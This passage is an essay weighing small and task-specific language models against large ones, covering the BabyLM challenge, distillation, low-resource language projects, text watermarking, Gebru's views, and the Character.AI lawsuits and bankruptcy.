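BabyLM models fall furthest behind chatbots in picking up new tasks from a few examples in the input. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, concluded that 100 million words are too few for a model to do this reliably. They cite research in which the necessary mechanism developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A BabyLM model therefore needs further training for each new task.

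Some ideas based on how children learn have also disappointed. In 2023, many teams tried training models on easy text before harder text, with little success. Adding pictures did not help either. New model designs and training methods have worked better. The contest expanded to Dutch and Chinese in 2026, and a separate competition, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), drew 18 teams. Like BERT, its two best systems were suited to analysing text rather than writing it.

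### Small models with large teachers

Many good small models depend on large ones, which is a serious objection to the small-model approach. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger model's probabilities or answers. DistilBERT, for example, has 66 million parameters and was distilled from the larger BERT.

Training a small model on a larger model's output can greatly improve its performance. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on examples generated by its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, it solved 47.0%.

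The BabyLM organizers have had to decide how much help an entrant's model may fairly get from a larger "teacher" model. If the entrant's model is given the probabilities the teacher assigns to words, all the words the teacher was trained on count towards the limit, but if it is given only text the teacher wrote, only that text counts. The second rule is generous, because a page written by a well-trained model can condense what that model learned from far more text. Even so, Choshen and colleagues report that no model in the track built around teacher feedback beat the best models trained without it, so a teacher seems to help less at this size than one might expect.

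Comma is a counterexample because Kandpal and colleagues kept text written by models out of its training data. It shows that developers can build a decent small model without a large teacher, though not yet one that competes with the best small models.

The objection therefore weakens the hope of abandoning large models altogether, but it does not justify making every model large. Developers can use one large model to train thousands of small ones. Running a model with 4 billion parameters takes about 1/44 as much arithmetic per token as running GPT-3, so the energy saved could soon offset the energy used to train the large model.

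Small models make the most sense for tasks that can be defined in advance. The winner of the first BabyLM contest came within six points of Llama 2 on language-understanding tasks after further training for each one. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents an open model with 4 billion parameters for one demanding job, searching for information and writing reports on it. A hospital could run a model of this size on its own computers, without sending patients' records to an outside company.

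Bender, who considers "AI" a marketing term for separate tools, also argues that the pursuit of generality has led to unsupported claims. She is right that a good score on a varied test does not prove general ability. But the same chatbot can now translate a letter, write software and help prove a theorem, so generality is more than marketing. A general model saves people from finding or building a new tool for each task, though nobody can test it as thoroughly as a single-purpose tool.

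### Languages with little text

Bender and colleagues cited research showing that over 90% of the world's languages, used by more than a billion people, had little or no support from language technology. They praised Masakhane, a project that involves African communities in building translation for their own languages without terabytes of text. Other groups have similar aims. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, developed Māori speech recognition from recordings its community contributed, and has insisted on keeping control of them. The start-up Lesan translates between English and two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea, Amharic and Tigrinya.

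A large multilingual model may better serve languages with little text, as Google's GShard did for Yoruba. Bender and colleagues cited mixed evidence. A version of BERT that covered 104 languages did better in four such languages than single-language models trained on comparable amounts of text. But a survey found that single-language versions of BERT with more text or a more suitable design generally beat the multilingual one across 29 tasks.

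These findings are compatible because sharing a model helps most when a language has little text of its own, while a dedicated model can do better once its developers collect more text or adapt the design. The text and tests that speakers produce can also improve both community projects and large models. AfroBench, a 2025 set of tests covering 64 African languages, found that large models still did much worse in these languages than in English.

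Even if a large company builds the best model for recognizing spoken Māori, it can still decide what to charge and whether to keep supporting the language. Te Hiku's control over its recordings gives Māori speakers some say in those decisions.

### Watermarks

Bender and colleagues suggested that if captioning for deaf people turned out to need large models, developers could perhaps watermark the models' text so that others could recognize it.

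In a simple version, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

If 140 of 200 tokens are in the favoured half, the count is more than five standard deviations above what chance would produce, and a false alarm is extremely unlikely. But in a text of 20 tokens, chance puts 14 or more in the favoured half about 6% of the time. The same proportion of favoured tokens is therefore much weaker evidence in a short comment than in a long article.

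Google DeepMind tested a more elaborate watermark, SynthID-Text, on about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated the watermarked answers about as highly as ordinary ones. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible.

Watermarks are least effective against people who want to deceive. They can rewrite the text, have another model paraphrase it, or run an open-weight model with the watermark switched off, so text without a watermark was not necessarily written by a person. Watermarks also don't show whether text is true. Officers could have learned from a watermark that a chatbot had written a report about a ship's cargo, but they would still have had to check the cargo.

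### One path or several?

In her October 2026 interview on 东方财富网, Gebru objected to the phrase "slowing AI" because it implies that there is only one path and that the only choice is how fast to follow it. She said that people who talk about slowing down usually have in mind giant models, giant data centres and a chat window, and she asked why that should be the only possible future.

She found DeepSeek instructive because it had used older hardware and become more efficient. But she said it was still taking the same approach, training a large model on huge amounts of data. She would rather see small organizations around the world develop small models for specific tasks. She wants enough time for proper testing, but doubts that the companies building large models mean the same thing by "slowing down" as she does.

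BabyLM, the Common Pile and the community language projects show that other paths exist, as Gebru argues. They are much less successful as substitutes for large models, since none has produced a model that can do original mathematics or handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Some of the most successful small models also come from the effort to build ever larger ones, which she wants to abandon.

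Building an alternative also doesn't stop anyone else from building larger models. People who fear the most capable systems want to restrain the companies developing them, as in OpenAI's proposal for common limits, and a good translation model for Tigrinya would not do that. But a government could pursue both aims by limiting the largest models and paying for small ones.

### The bright line

Bender and colleagues ended with their strongest warning, calling work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". They wanted researchers to understand its effects on society well enough to prevent foreseeable harm, and to design for specific uses together with the people affected.

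The critics had good reason to expect trouble even from simple programs. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned what people typed into questions. Bender recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, although he had expected anyone who saw its rules to realize that it understood nothing. She argues that today's chatbots encourage the same illusion by taking turns in conversation and calling themselves "I". Small programs can therefore also do harm by imitating people, but a large model can keep up the imitation for months and on any subject.

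Character.AI made a business out of it by offering chatbots that play characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become deeply attached to one of its characters. Other families sued too. The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026.

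The settlements left open whether the chatbots caused the deaths. But it was foreseeable that some lonely teenagers would come to rely on a character that always answers, and a pre-mortem would very probably have raised it. The company introduced its main restriction on minors only after the deaths, the sequence Bender and colleagues had wanted to prevent. These cases support treating the bright line as a demand for evidence before a product goes on sale, especially to children. They don't show that companion chatbots harm most of their users, and some adults may well benefit from them.

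Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show how much. A buyer has since won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the company says the service will continue. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Under the company's plan, the new owner will receive adults' chats with the platform's characters, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.
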